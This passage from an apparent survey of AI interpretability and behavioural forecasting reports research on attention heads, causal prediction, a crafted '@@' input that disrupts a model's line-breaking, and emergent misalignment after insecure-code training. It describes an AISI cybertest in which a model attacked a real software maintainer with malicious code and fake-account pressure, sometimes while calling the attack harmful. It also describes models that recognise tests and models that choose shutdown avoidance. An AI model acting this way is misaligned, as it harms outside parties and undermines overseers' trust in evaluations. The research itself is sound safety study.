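|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | Valid | Valid | Training |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | Invalid | Invalid | Training |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | Valid | Invalid | Final test only |

The two rules agree on every training string, so a network can classify them all correctly using either rule. The final test consists of 1,000 strings that a network will accept if it counts and reject if it checks nesting.

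All 270 networks got at least 99% of familiar strings right. On the new strings, 66 networks accepted everything, 28 rejected at least 90%, and many fell in between. Another 18 accepted a new string if and only if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the finished network suppresses it only on familiar strings.

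Part of this pattern is predictable from the code. None of the 90 one-layer networks learned nesting, so we can predict that a network with one layer won't follow that rule. This prediction is based on many training runs, not on a proof like Hahn's. Two-layer networks usually leaned towards nesting, and three-layer networks varied enormously. The random seed also made a difference, as did weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero.

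### Reading the rule from attention

To forecast which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues measured how each of its attention heads divided its attention among the brackets in familiar strings. They took this measurement at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. One might expect a network that checks nesting to distinguish the positions where closing brackets so far outnumber opening ones. In `()))`, these are the third and fourth positions. A head that divides its attention as 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 distinguishes them, and so does one with 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it distinguished the two kinds of position on at least 80% of the strings that contained both.

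Of the two- and three-layer networks with a hierarchical head, 96% went on to reject most of the new strings. But checking for this head missed 32% of the networks that rejected most of the new strings.

A fair comparison with other forecasts needs a measure that doesn't depend on the cutoff between yes and no. The usual choice is AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Suppose two nesting networks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two other networks score 0.5 and 0.1. The nesting network has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75.

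Li and colleagues compared attention with three hyperparameters (the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the weight decay) as predictors of a network's behaviour. In one test, the networks being predicted had the same mix of hyperparameters as the networks used to fit the predictor. In the other, they had a combination of layer count and weight decay that was absent from the networks used for fitting.

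| Basis of the forecast | Familiar settings | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When people have already tried a training recipe many times, its settings predict behaviour on new inputs better than attention does. For a new recipe, the settings are almost useless, but attention still helps. Attention also helps distinguish networks with the same depth and weight decay. In every such group with a real mixture of outcomes, the median network without a hierarchical head did no better than the bottom quarter of those with one.

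These networks have only 53,000 to 153,000 weights. Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models, each with about 19 million weights, that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that has learned English grammar moves "does" to the front, while one that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The training examples fit both rules. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so we can't tell from the training recipe which rule a model learned.

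Models with a head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences were more likely to follow the grammatical rule on new ones (AUC-ROC 0.76). However, forecasting from this head was only slightly more accurate than always forecasting the grammatical rule. The published rates imply that it was right for about 57 of the 79 models, compared with 53.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

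To test whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket networks to spread its attention evenly, which removes any hierarchical pattern. The effect depended on the type of head. Some heads always attend to the positions that break the nesting rule, and networks with these heads got worse at nesting, as expected. Other heads attend to those positions only if the string also ends with too many closing brackets, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. Networks with these heads got better at nesting, so the heads had been working against the nesting rule even though they were a sign of it.

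Similarly, a street full of fire engines is good evidence of a fire, although they are there to put it out. Li and colleagues don't know why the heads behave this way. They suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

The reversal, however, appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as a forecaster has to, removing the patterns tended to make nesting worse for both types. In the question-forming models, removing the predictive heads' attention patterns made almost no difference. Heads could therefore predict a model's behaviour without causing it, but the most striking cases aren't quite the ones a forecaster would have relied on.

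If removing a component does little harm on familiar inputs, that is only weak evidence that the component doesn't matter on other inputs. In the same experiment, spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often had a large effect on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that decides where to break lines of text. Removing its internal count of characters hardly matters at familiar line widths but causes more errors as lines get longer.

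Li and colleagues connect their approach to an old dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists think that successful theories describe things that exist, such as electrons. Instrumentalists think that a theory succeeds if it predicts what people observe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation refer to real things in the network is realist. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side and treat a hierarchical head as a trace of the rule, whether or not it is part of the mechanism.

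That is reasonable if the goal is to predict behaviour, but a trace is only as reliable as its connection to the thing it indicates. In these experiments the connection came from training the networks in the same way, and nobody knows whether it would hold in a network trained differently. If causes are more dependable than traces when conditions change, realists have a practical argument as well as a philosophical one.

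### Forecasting which answers are wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested that argument on the instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B. They tried to predict whether the model would answer questions correctly on five tasks whose mechanisms earlier researchers had at least partly worked out.

One task is to name the person who appears only once in a sentence such as "Then, Anna and Ben were working at the shop. Ben decided to give a book to". The model stores whether that person came first or second, then uses this position to retrieve the name. The main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has used this mechanism:

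1. Run the new prompt and note the answer. If it is "Anna", the stored position should be "first".
2. Take a prompt that the model already gets right, such as one where Carl and Dora are working and Carl gives something away. The right answer is "Dora".
3. Copy the activations that hold the position from the new prompt into this one. If they really hold "first", the model should now answer "Carl".
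4. Repeat this with other prompts that the model gets right. The more often the swap works, the more likely the original answer is to be correct.

This is an interchange intervention used for a new purpose. It doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new prompt, but it assumes that answers are probably right when the usual mechanism produces them and probably wrong otherwise.

Value probing, which needs less computation, trains a simple classifier to distinguish the possible values of the stored variable, here "first" and "second". If the classifier has low confidence about which value a new prompt has produced, the model's answer is suspect.

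The researchers compared these methods with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its own answer, and with linear probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers. Some probes used activations outside the known mechanism, and others used the last token of the prompt, a common choice in earlier work. On prompts like those used to develop the methods, the simpler methods were often as good. When the task was to judge whether a price falls within a range, a probe on the last token scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907.

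The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. Half of the test cases had wrong answers. The table gives AUC-ROC for one change per task, and its confidence column shows the best of the four versions they tried.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe outside the mechanism | Probe on last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
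| Price within a range, new currency sign | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Name that isn't repeated, Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Country of a city, different examples in prompt | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting extra option | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Refusing to discuss Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

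Counterfactual simulation ranked first in 8 of the 10 changed settings. Value probing was less reliable. Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour under such changes.

Part of the advantage could come from the method, since counterfactual simulation runs the model many more times than a probe does. Keeping the method fixed and changing only the features is more informative. With Chinese names, a probe on the stored position scored 0.81, against 0.61 on the last token and 0.54 outside the mechanism. With the new currency sign, the scores were 0.69, 0.63 and 0.56. Causal features themselves therefore seem to help. However, when the researchers rephrased the name task, the probe outside the mechanism did best of the three.

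Some activations in early layers had a causal role, passing interchange interventions almost perfectly, but were poor predictors of whether the answer would be correct. This is probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

These results don't refute Li and colleagues, who were forecasting which of many networks had learned a certain rule. A by-product of learning the rule can be enough to identify those networks. Huang and colleagues forecast which of one network's answers would be wrong, which depends on what happened during that particular run. Their kind of forecast is more useful to an auditor with a single finished model, but someone has to find the mechanism first. For the exam questions, which range from algebra to international law, the only known mechanism was the one for choosing among lettered options, and using it improved only slightly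 on forecasts based on the model's confidence.

### An input designed to mislead

Researchers can also use a mechanism to devise a new input that should make the model fail. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text.

The task is harder for a language model than it looks, because the model receives only tokens, not the layout of the page. In one prompt with lines of up to 50 characters, the last line has reached 42 characters and the next word is "aluminum". The word doesn't fit, so the model should start a new line, whereas a shorter word such as "tin" would fit.

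Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude adds up the lengths of the tokens to estimate how many characters the current line contains. It keeps a similar estimate of the width of earlier lines. Some attention heads compare the two estimates and attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head can't tell 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads, each most sensitive at a different distance. Later features combine the remaining space with the length of the planned word. When the researchers changed the internal character count, Claude changed its decision about the line break.

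The researchers then looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In files that record changes to code, the heads also attend to the marker "@@", after which it can make sense to restart the count. The researchers therefore expected that "@@" in ordinary prose would draw some of the heads' attention and disrupt the count, even if the line stayed the same length. When they inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt, the heads divided their attention between "@@" and the previous line break, as expected, and Claude no longer predicted the next line break properly.

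Any odd pair of characters might have had the same effect, so Gurnee and colleagues also tried 180 different pairs in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break somewhat from 0.79 in the original prompt, but a line break usually remained the most likely next token. A few pairs badly disrupted the prediction, and most of these also looked like code or separators. The more a pair diverted the counting heads' attention, the more it tended to affect the line-break prediction.

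This forecast succeeded against a sensible baseline and on a working commercial model. The success is narrow, because the forecast gave the direction of the effect but not its size, and the comparison used a single prompt. Someone who knew nothing about the heads might also have guessed that a piece of code would confuse a model reading prose, but that guess wouldn't explain why some code-like pairs matter more than others. The attention measurements partly explain this.

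### A contest on olympiad problems

No one has a comparable account of how a language model solves a hard mathematics problem. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a competition linked to the AI Mathematical Olympiad, tests whether researchers can still predict when a correct solution is fragile. The Fields Model Initiative's web page *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* calls for methods for telling "which AI truly understands the problem".

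*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest in which contestants receive a mathematics problem and a model that solves it, and have to forecast whether the model will also cope with changed versions of the problem. The organisers rename variables, add typing errors or irrelevant facts, or move the same mathematics to a different subject. They also make some problems impossible to solve, to see whether the model notices. On one problem, such changes reduced the accuracy of a model called Qwen3.5 from 100% to 10%.

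The organisers tested two simple forecasting methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence as it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures came from a small sample and have wide margins of error.

The organisers planned to publish the final ranking in December 2026. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) give provisional results for their own entry. They also question the 58% score, because the organisers picked the layer that happened to do best. The average layer scored 50%, and a fairer way of choosing the layer gave 55%.

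Their entry predicts that solutions to easier problems will be more robust. It estimates difficulty with probes that predict, from the model's activations, how long a reference model would reason about a problem. On the hidden validation cases for models under 10 billion weights, it predicted 10 of 14 correctly, while a fixed guess for each model got 9. In the track that adds a 120-billion-weight model, it predicted 14 of 21 correctly, against 12 for fixed guesses. The probes read only the smaller models in that track too, because the larger one didn't fit in the available memory.

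The entry did better on 34 published cases, getting 28 right, compared with 24 for a forecast based on the length of the problem's text and 18 for fixed guesses. But the team had used these cases to decide that easier problems should count as sturdier. On another collection of problems, with one of the same models, harder problems tended to be sturdier, and the AUC-ROC fell from 0.88 to 0.35. A rival method that had scored 0.87 on the team's own tests got only 4 of the 14 hidden cases right.

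Ishraq and colleagues have a plausible explanation for these difficulties. Whenever two models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed, so fragility seems to depend more on the problem than on how a particular model reasons. On olympiad problems, the label depended mostly on whether a model detected an added contradiction. In a separate test with contradictory problems, one model never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44% of those attempts it gave the answer to the original problem. A probe for difficulty isn't designed to detect whether a model checks its premises. A forecast based on mechanisms would have to start with the one for detecting contradictions, if the models have one.

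### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Critics of mechanistic interpretability doubt that researchers will ever find such mechanisms for the behaviour that matters most. In a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that nobody should expect a short account of their parts to explain what they do. They also think years of effort have produced too little of practical use. They would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity that represent whole concepts and testing whether people can use them to monitor and control a model.

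An earlier study by DeepMind gives their argument some support. In 2023 its researchers analysed how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. They found heads that seemed to represent an option's place in the list. This mechanism held up in tests on ordinary questions, but it only partly explained the model's behaviour when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random labels.

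After its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Complete reverse-engineering is no longer the team's main goal. It prefers to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task where it can measure progress, and try the simplest method first. This differs from Hendrycks and Hiscott's position because the team still looks inside models and will use a complicated method if it beats the simple ones.

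Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks full understanding is still worth pursuing, because someone who knows why a system works can better predict and fix its failures. He trains transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that their circuits are small enough to follow. One circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the whole text. Gao and his co-workers predicted that a longer text would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. But these are small models built to be readable, and training them takes a lot of compute for what they can do.

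The forecasts in this section support each side on different questions. Hyperparameters were the best predictor for networks trained with familiar settings, and plain confidence was the best for the longer Harry Potter passages. In both cases, a team that began with a complicated method would have wasted its effort. But Huang and colleagues gained most on the tasks whose mechanisms they knew best, as Gao would expect, although those were also the simplest tasks.

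DeepMind's approach works well when people already know which failure they are worried about, because they can collect examples and compare methods. It helps less with failures nobody has imagined. For example, Gurnee and colleagues had no collection of prose containing "@@" on which to compare detectors, and they thought of trying "@@" only because they had found the heads that count characters.

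## Behavioural explanation, from test scores to beliefs and goals

Researchers needed access to Claude's activations to find the attention heads that count characters. Most people who want to predict what an AI system will do have only its past behaviour. They can describe that behaviour with weaker or stronger claims, from reporting test scores to attributing beliefs and goals to the system.

The most cautious description is a measured regularity, such as how the error rate rises with the length of a problem. Suppose a model solves 81% of two-step problems and 66% of four-step problems. Both figures are consistent with getting each step right 90% of the time, and at that rate the model should solve 43% of eight-step problems. A bolder description names a disposition, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The boldest attributes beliefs, goals or a character to the model,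 as when a user says that a chatbot changed its answer because it wanted to please her.

### The sleeping power of opium

Saying that a model agreed with a user because it is sycophantic only restates that it agreed, if the agreement is the only evidence of sycophancy. A would-be doctor in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673) makes the same mistake when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleeping power.

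Still, the doctor's answer attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to, say, the late hour, and anyone who accepts it can predict what the drug will do to the next patient. Calling a model sycophantic likewise implies that it agrees because of what the user thinks, not because the user is right. To test this, two users could submit the same poem, one saying she is proud of it and the other that she hates it. If the model's verdict follows the user's, we can predict that it will do the same with business plans. If that prediction fails, the model's sycophancy is narrower than the label suggests.

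A disposition can therefore explain why a model praised the poem to one user and not to the other, but not why this model flatters people when another model doesn't. Similarly, the error rate per step explains why a model gets longer problems wrong more often, but not why it gets any step wrong.

Beliefs and goals are harder to test because they only predict behaviour in combination. A woman who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. Her act fits both explanations, so an observer needs to see what else she does. But a correct attribution helps predict many other acts. If she expects rain, she will probably also bring in the washing.

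### Forecasting what a model rarely does

Measured regularities in a model's behaviour can be enough to forecast behaviour that nobody has yet seen. A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts, find no dangerous answers, and then release it to people who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used tests that produced no dangerous answers to estimate the risk of such answers after release.

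A single answer either shows the bad behaviour or doesn't, but each prompt also has a probability of producing it, which may be one in a million. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. They assume that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

and fit the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

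Suppose the level is 10<sup>−6</sup> for one prompt in 100 and 10<sup>−4</sup> for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the level is about 0.2% for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for one in 100,000. A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 tests should then expect some after release.

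The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their set-ups, the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler forecast, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

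Jones and colleagues then turned to misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller in the cases that mattered most, where no test prompt had made the misaligned choice the more likely one. In those cases, their forecasts were off by 14 points, against 18 for the simpler method.

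A model's choice on a questionnaire is weak evidence of what it would do on a real task. The method also assumes that people will send the same kinds of prompts after release as in the test, and the researchers checked its predictions only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Within those limits it predicts well, but it doesn't explain why one prompt is riskier than another.

### Whose beliefs and goals?

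Taking what Dennett called the intentional stance means predicting that a system will do what is rational given its goals and information. This is useful for language models because it works in situations that nobody has measured. A user who asks an AI agent to fix a bug can predict that it will look for the faulty file, change it and run the tests, without knowing its past error rates or its circuits. Dennett thought it beside the point to ask whether a chess computer really has beliefs, as long as attributing them helps people predict its moves.

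A chess computer can be described as wanting to win in every game, but a language model can argue for a policy in one conversation and against it in the next. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and two co-authors, suggests that people should attribute beliefs and goals to the character a model is playing, not to the model. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object and answers the player's questions. If the player asks what the object is and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person playing honestly would have had one object in mind from the start.

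A chatbot's behaviour can be harmful even if we treat it as role-play. Shanahan and his co-authors point out that a system playing a character who wants to survive could do real damage if it can send emails or spend money.

More recent accounts try to explain why a chatbot usually acts as the same character. A model trained to predict human text has to predict many kinds of writer and fictional character. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. On this view, people can predict an assistant's behaviour from its character, much as readers can guess what a familiar character in a novel would do. The view also implies that training that changes one trait may change others that tend to appear with it in human writing.

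A sceptic can answer that the intentional stance succeeds here only because the models imitate people. A model that pleads when someone threatens to switch it off may be writing what characters in stories write, without having a goal that would guide its behaviour elsewhere. The two explanations make different predictions when imitating people and pursuing the goal would lead to different behaviour. GPT-4's trouble with counting 29 letters, for example, suggests imitation rather than a goal of counting correctly. It is better evidence of a goal if a system keeps trying new methods after the usual ones fail, although people also write about persistence, so a model could be imitating that too.

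A disposition can be real even if it was learned by imitation, which is how people acquire manners. The objection still gives a reason to distrust forecasts about situations that human text seldom describes.

### Insecure code and bad characters

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment.

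The researchers found the effect partly by accident, according to *On emergent misalignment*, a commentary that collects early reactions. In an earlier project, they had trained models to write unsafe code to see whether the models could report that they did so. The models gave themselves low scores when asked whether they were aligned with human values, so the researchers checked whether they were.

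Before publishing the result, Owain Evans, one of the researchers, surveyed other researchers, mixing the real findings into a long list of possible ones. They rated the real findings highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans, though many readers said after publication that the result was obvious. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome". Colin Fraser, another commentator, had expected changes to some of a model's preferences to disturb others unpredictably, but was still surprised. The writer known as roon came closest to expecting the result, because he already thought that chatbots draw on characters from their early training. The general phenomenon didn't surprise him, but its breadth did.

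The control experiments summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) show that the idea of a character does more than restate the model's behaviour. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, so bad code alone can't explain it. The idea of a character can, because a person who slips security holes into a stranger's program is malicious, while one who supplies them to a computer security class is being helpful.

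Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the result and looked for its cause inside GPT-4o. Training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had a similar effect. After training on wrong car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after such training. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and strengthened each one to see whether the original GPT-4o would misbehave. They named the most effective feature "toxic persona"; it is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced such answers.

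Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned many characters from human text, some of them bad. Training on the new examples strengthens a bad character because that makes the wrong answers more probable, and it makes the character's other behaviours more probable too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports part of this explanation by locating the relevant directions in another model, Qwen2.5-14B, before any harmful training.

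Other results suggest that "the model turned evil" is too simple an explanation. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, in eight models after training on 13 datasets. They found that models could misbehave at almost the same overall rate but in quite different ways.

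A model may give misaligned answers even without training on bad examples. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports training models on harmless material. Of the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9%) counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on scatological preferences. An earlier study had found a rate of 4.0% after training on misaligned code. Either harmless but odd training material can also bring out a bad character, or the usual test partly measures something else.

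*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the effect is sensitive to small details of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. The experiments also found little evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause still contested, because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data. The persona account has the best support from interventions, but mostly in GPT-4o.

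### An attack the model called harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

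Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. One possible explanation is therefore that it wanted to avoid harm and was mistaken about the facts. Another is that it was set on finishing the task and would have attacked anyway. The attack fits both, so AISI's researchers changed the facts available to the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, describe the experiment:

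1. In long tasks, the software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary from just before the attack.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.
3. They let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary, with another program inventing the responses of the internet.
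4. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether attacking would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. This suggests that a mistake about the facts was not the whole cause, because correcting it should have stopped the attack. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore changed its behaviour far more than evidence of harm had.

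Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question, since the mismatch was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect Mythos 5 of "motivated reasoning". For example, the model noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason.

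This evidence comes from the model's own answers and written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused its actions. The direct question may also have made Mythos 5 consider something it otherwise ignored. Across the models, 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Either way, the beliefs a model states in an interview are a poor guide to what it will do during a task.

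### Same behaviour, different causes

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, but they gave different reasons in their written reasoning. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. If those reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 would probably become more likely to attack if an attack became easier, and Opus 5.5 probably would not, even though both scored zero.

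Many different algorithms can perform the same task, which is a standing weakness of behavioural accounts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as a common motive for looking inside models. More tests help only if the possible causes lead to different behaviour in situations that people can test.

Another weakness is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In only 2% of the simulated challenges, Mythos 5 suggested that its values might be under test, but when asked afterwards, it identified this purpose in 45%. Later Claude models attacked far less often and were much more likely to recognise the test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test.

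Detecting a simulation can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described the responses it was receiving as fabricated. Believing this may have made it attack more readily, in which case its score of 32% would overstate the danger. But Mythos 5's output also described its targets as simulated when they were real people, so such statements are a weak reason to dismiss a model's behaviour.

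### Checking inner accounts against behaviour

In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) recall that behaviourists in the 1950s tried to explain human behaviour entirely through stimulus and response. That approach couldn't account for language learning or working memory, and psychologists turned to mental representations. Davies and Khakzar want AI researchers to make the same move, but they regard behavioural and mechanistic explanations as complementary.

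Psychologists continued to use behavioural experiments after that change. Williams and colleagues argue that people who study neural networks should do the same, because behaviour shows what needs explaining and limits which mechanisms are plausible. They recommend studying unusual cases and patterns of failure rather than simple success rates. For example, a child who forgets to carry when multiplying makes a recognisable kind of mistake. Researchers also judge most interventions inside a network by their effect on its output.

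The toxic persona feature can signal misalignment before a behavioural test detects it, but interpreting that signal still depends on behavioural tests. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the feature became more active at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Without those later scores, nobody would have known that the early activity was a warning. The feature was also more active in a model that had been trained to cheat on programming tasks and scored zero on the same test. Broader behavioural tests showed that this model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

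## The levels compared on one calculation and one audit

Few researchers have explained the same behaviour at all three levels, so it is hard to tell whether one kind of account is better or has just been applied to easier cases. Addition in language models is an exception. Researchers have studied the code that splits up numbers, the features that compute the sum, and the pattern in the models' mistakes. They used different models, so their findings don't combine into a complete explanation of any one model, but they show what each kind of account is good for.

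### How the code splits a number

The tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the code that cuts text into tokens, has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and it cuts longer numbers into threes from the left. A pattern on one line of OpenAI's published tokeniser code sets this rule. The numbers 36 and 59 are therefore one token each, and the rule has no effect on their sum. It does affect longer sums, such as 8302080 + 3529456:

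| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Sum | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

If the cuts start from the right, the pieces line up. The middle piece of the sum is 302 + 529 = 831, plus at most a 1 carried from the piece to its right. If the cuts start from the left, the first pieces of the two numbers add up to 1182, which has four digits. The first token of the sum holds only 118, so the 2 moves into the next token, where a carry from 208 + 945 turns it into a 3.

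Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested whether this matters. They gave the models 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, each after eight worked examples. They couldn't change OpenAI's tokeniser, so they put a comma after every three digits, counting from the right, which forces it to split the numbers there. With commas, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

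Commas seem to help because they change the direction of the cuts, not because people usually write long numbers with them or because the extra tokens give the network more computation. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hashes worked about as well as commas. Separators that kept the cuts starting from the left did not help, and neither did padding the sum with spaces. When the examples showed the models how to rewrite a sum with commas before answering, they did nearly as well as when the commas were already there.

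Both models date from March 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The experiment is still a good example of a code-level explanation, because the weights stayed the same while their input changed.

### Which sums go wrong

Singh and Strouse then gave GPT-3.5 a larger set of 1,300 sums. With the usual cuts from the left, it got about 94% right when the answer had as many digits as the longer of the two numbers. When a final carry added a digit, as in the example above, it got only 8.25% right. With cuts from the right, it got 98% of the whole set right.

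When the model got a longer answer wrong, it always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, apart from a few malformed replies. In the example, the fourth digit moves into the next token. The number of carries made no clear difference, although a person adding on paper has more chances to slip when there are more carries. Singh and Strouse take this pattern as a sign that the model follows some systematic procedure, instead of loosely matching each sum to similar ones from its training.

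Someone who had read only the tokeniser's code could have predicted errors where the pieces don't line up, but would have predicted too many. The pieces of a seven-digit number don't line up with those of an eight-digit number either. In 600 of the sums in the set, the numbers had different lengths and the answer was no longer than the longer number. GPT-3.5 made 56 mistakes across all the sums without a longer answer, so it must have got at least 544 of these 600 right. The code explains why commas help, but people had to test the model to find out which misalignments cause errors.

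### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They labelled the features by recording when each was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The graph contained two main paths:

1. Some features respond to the rough size of the numbers. They lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92.
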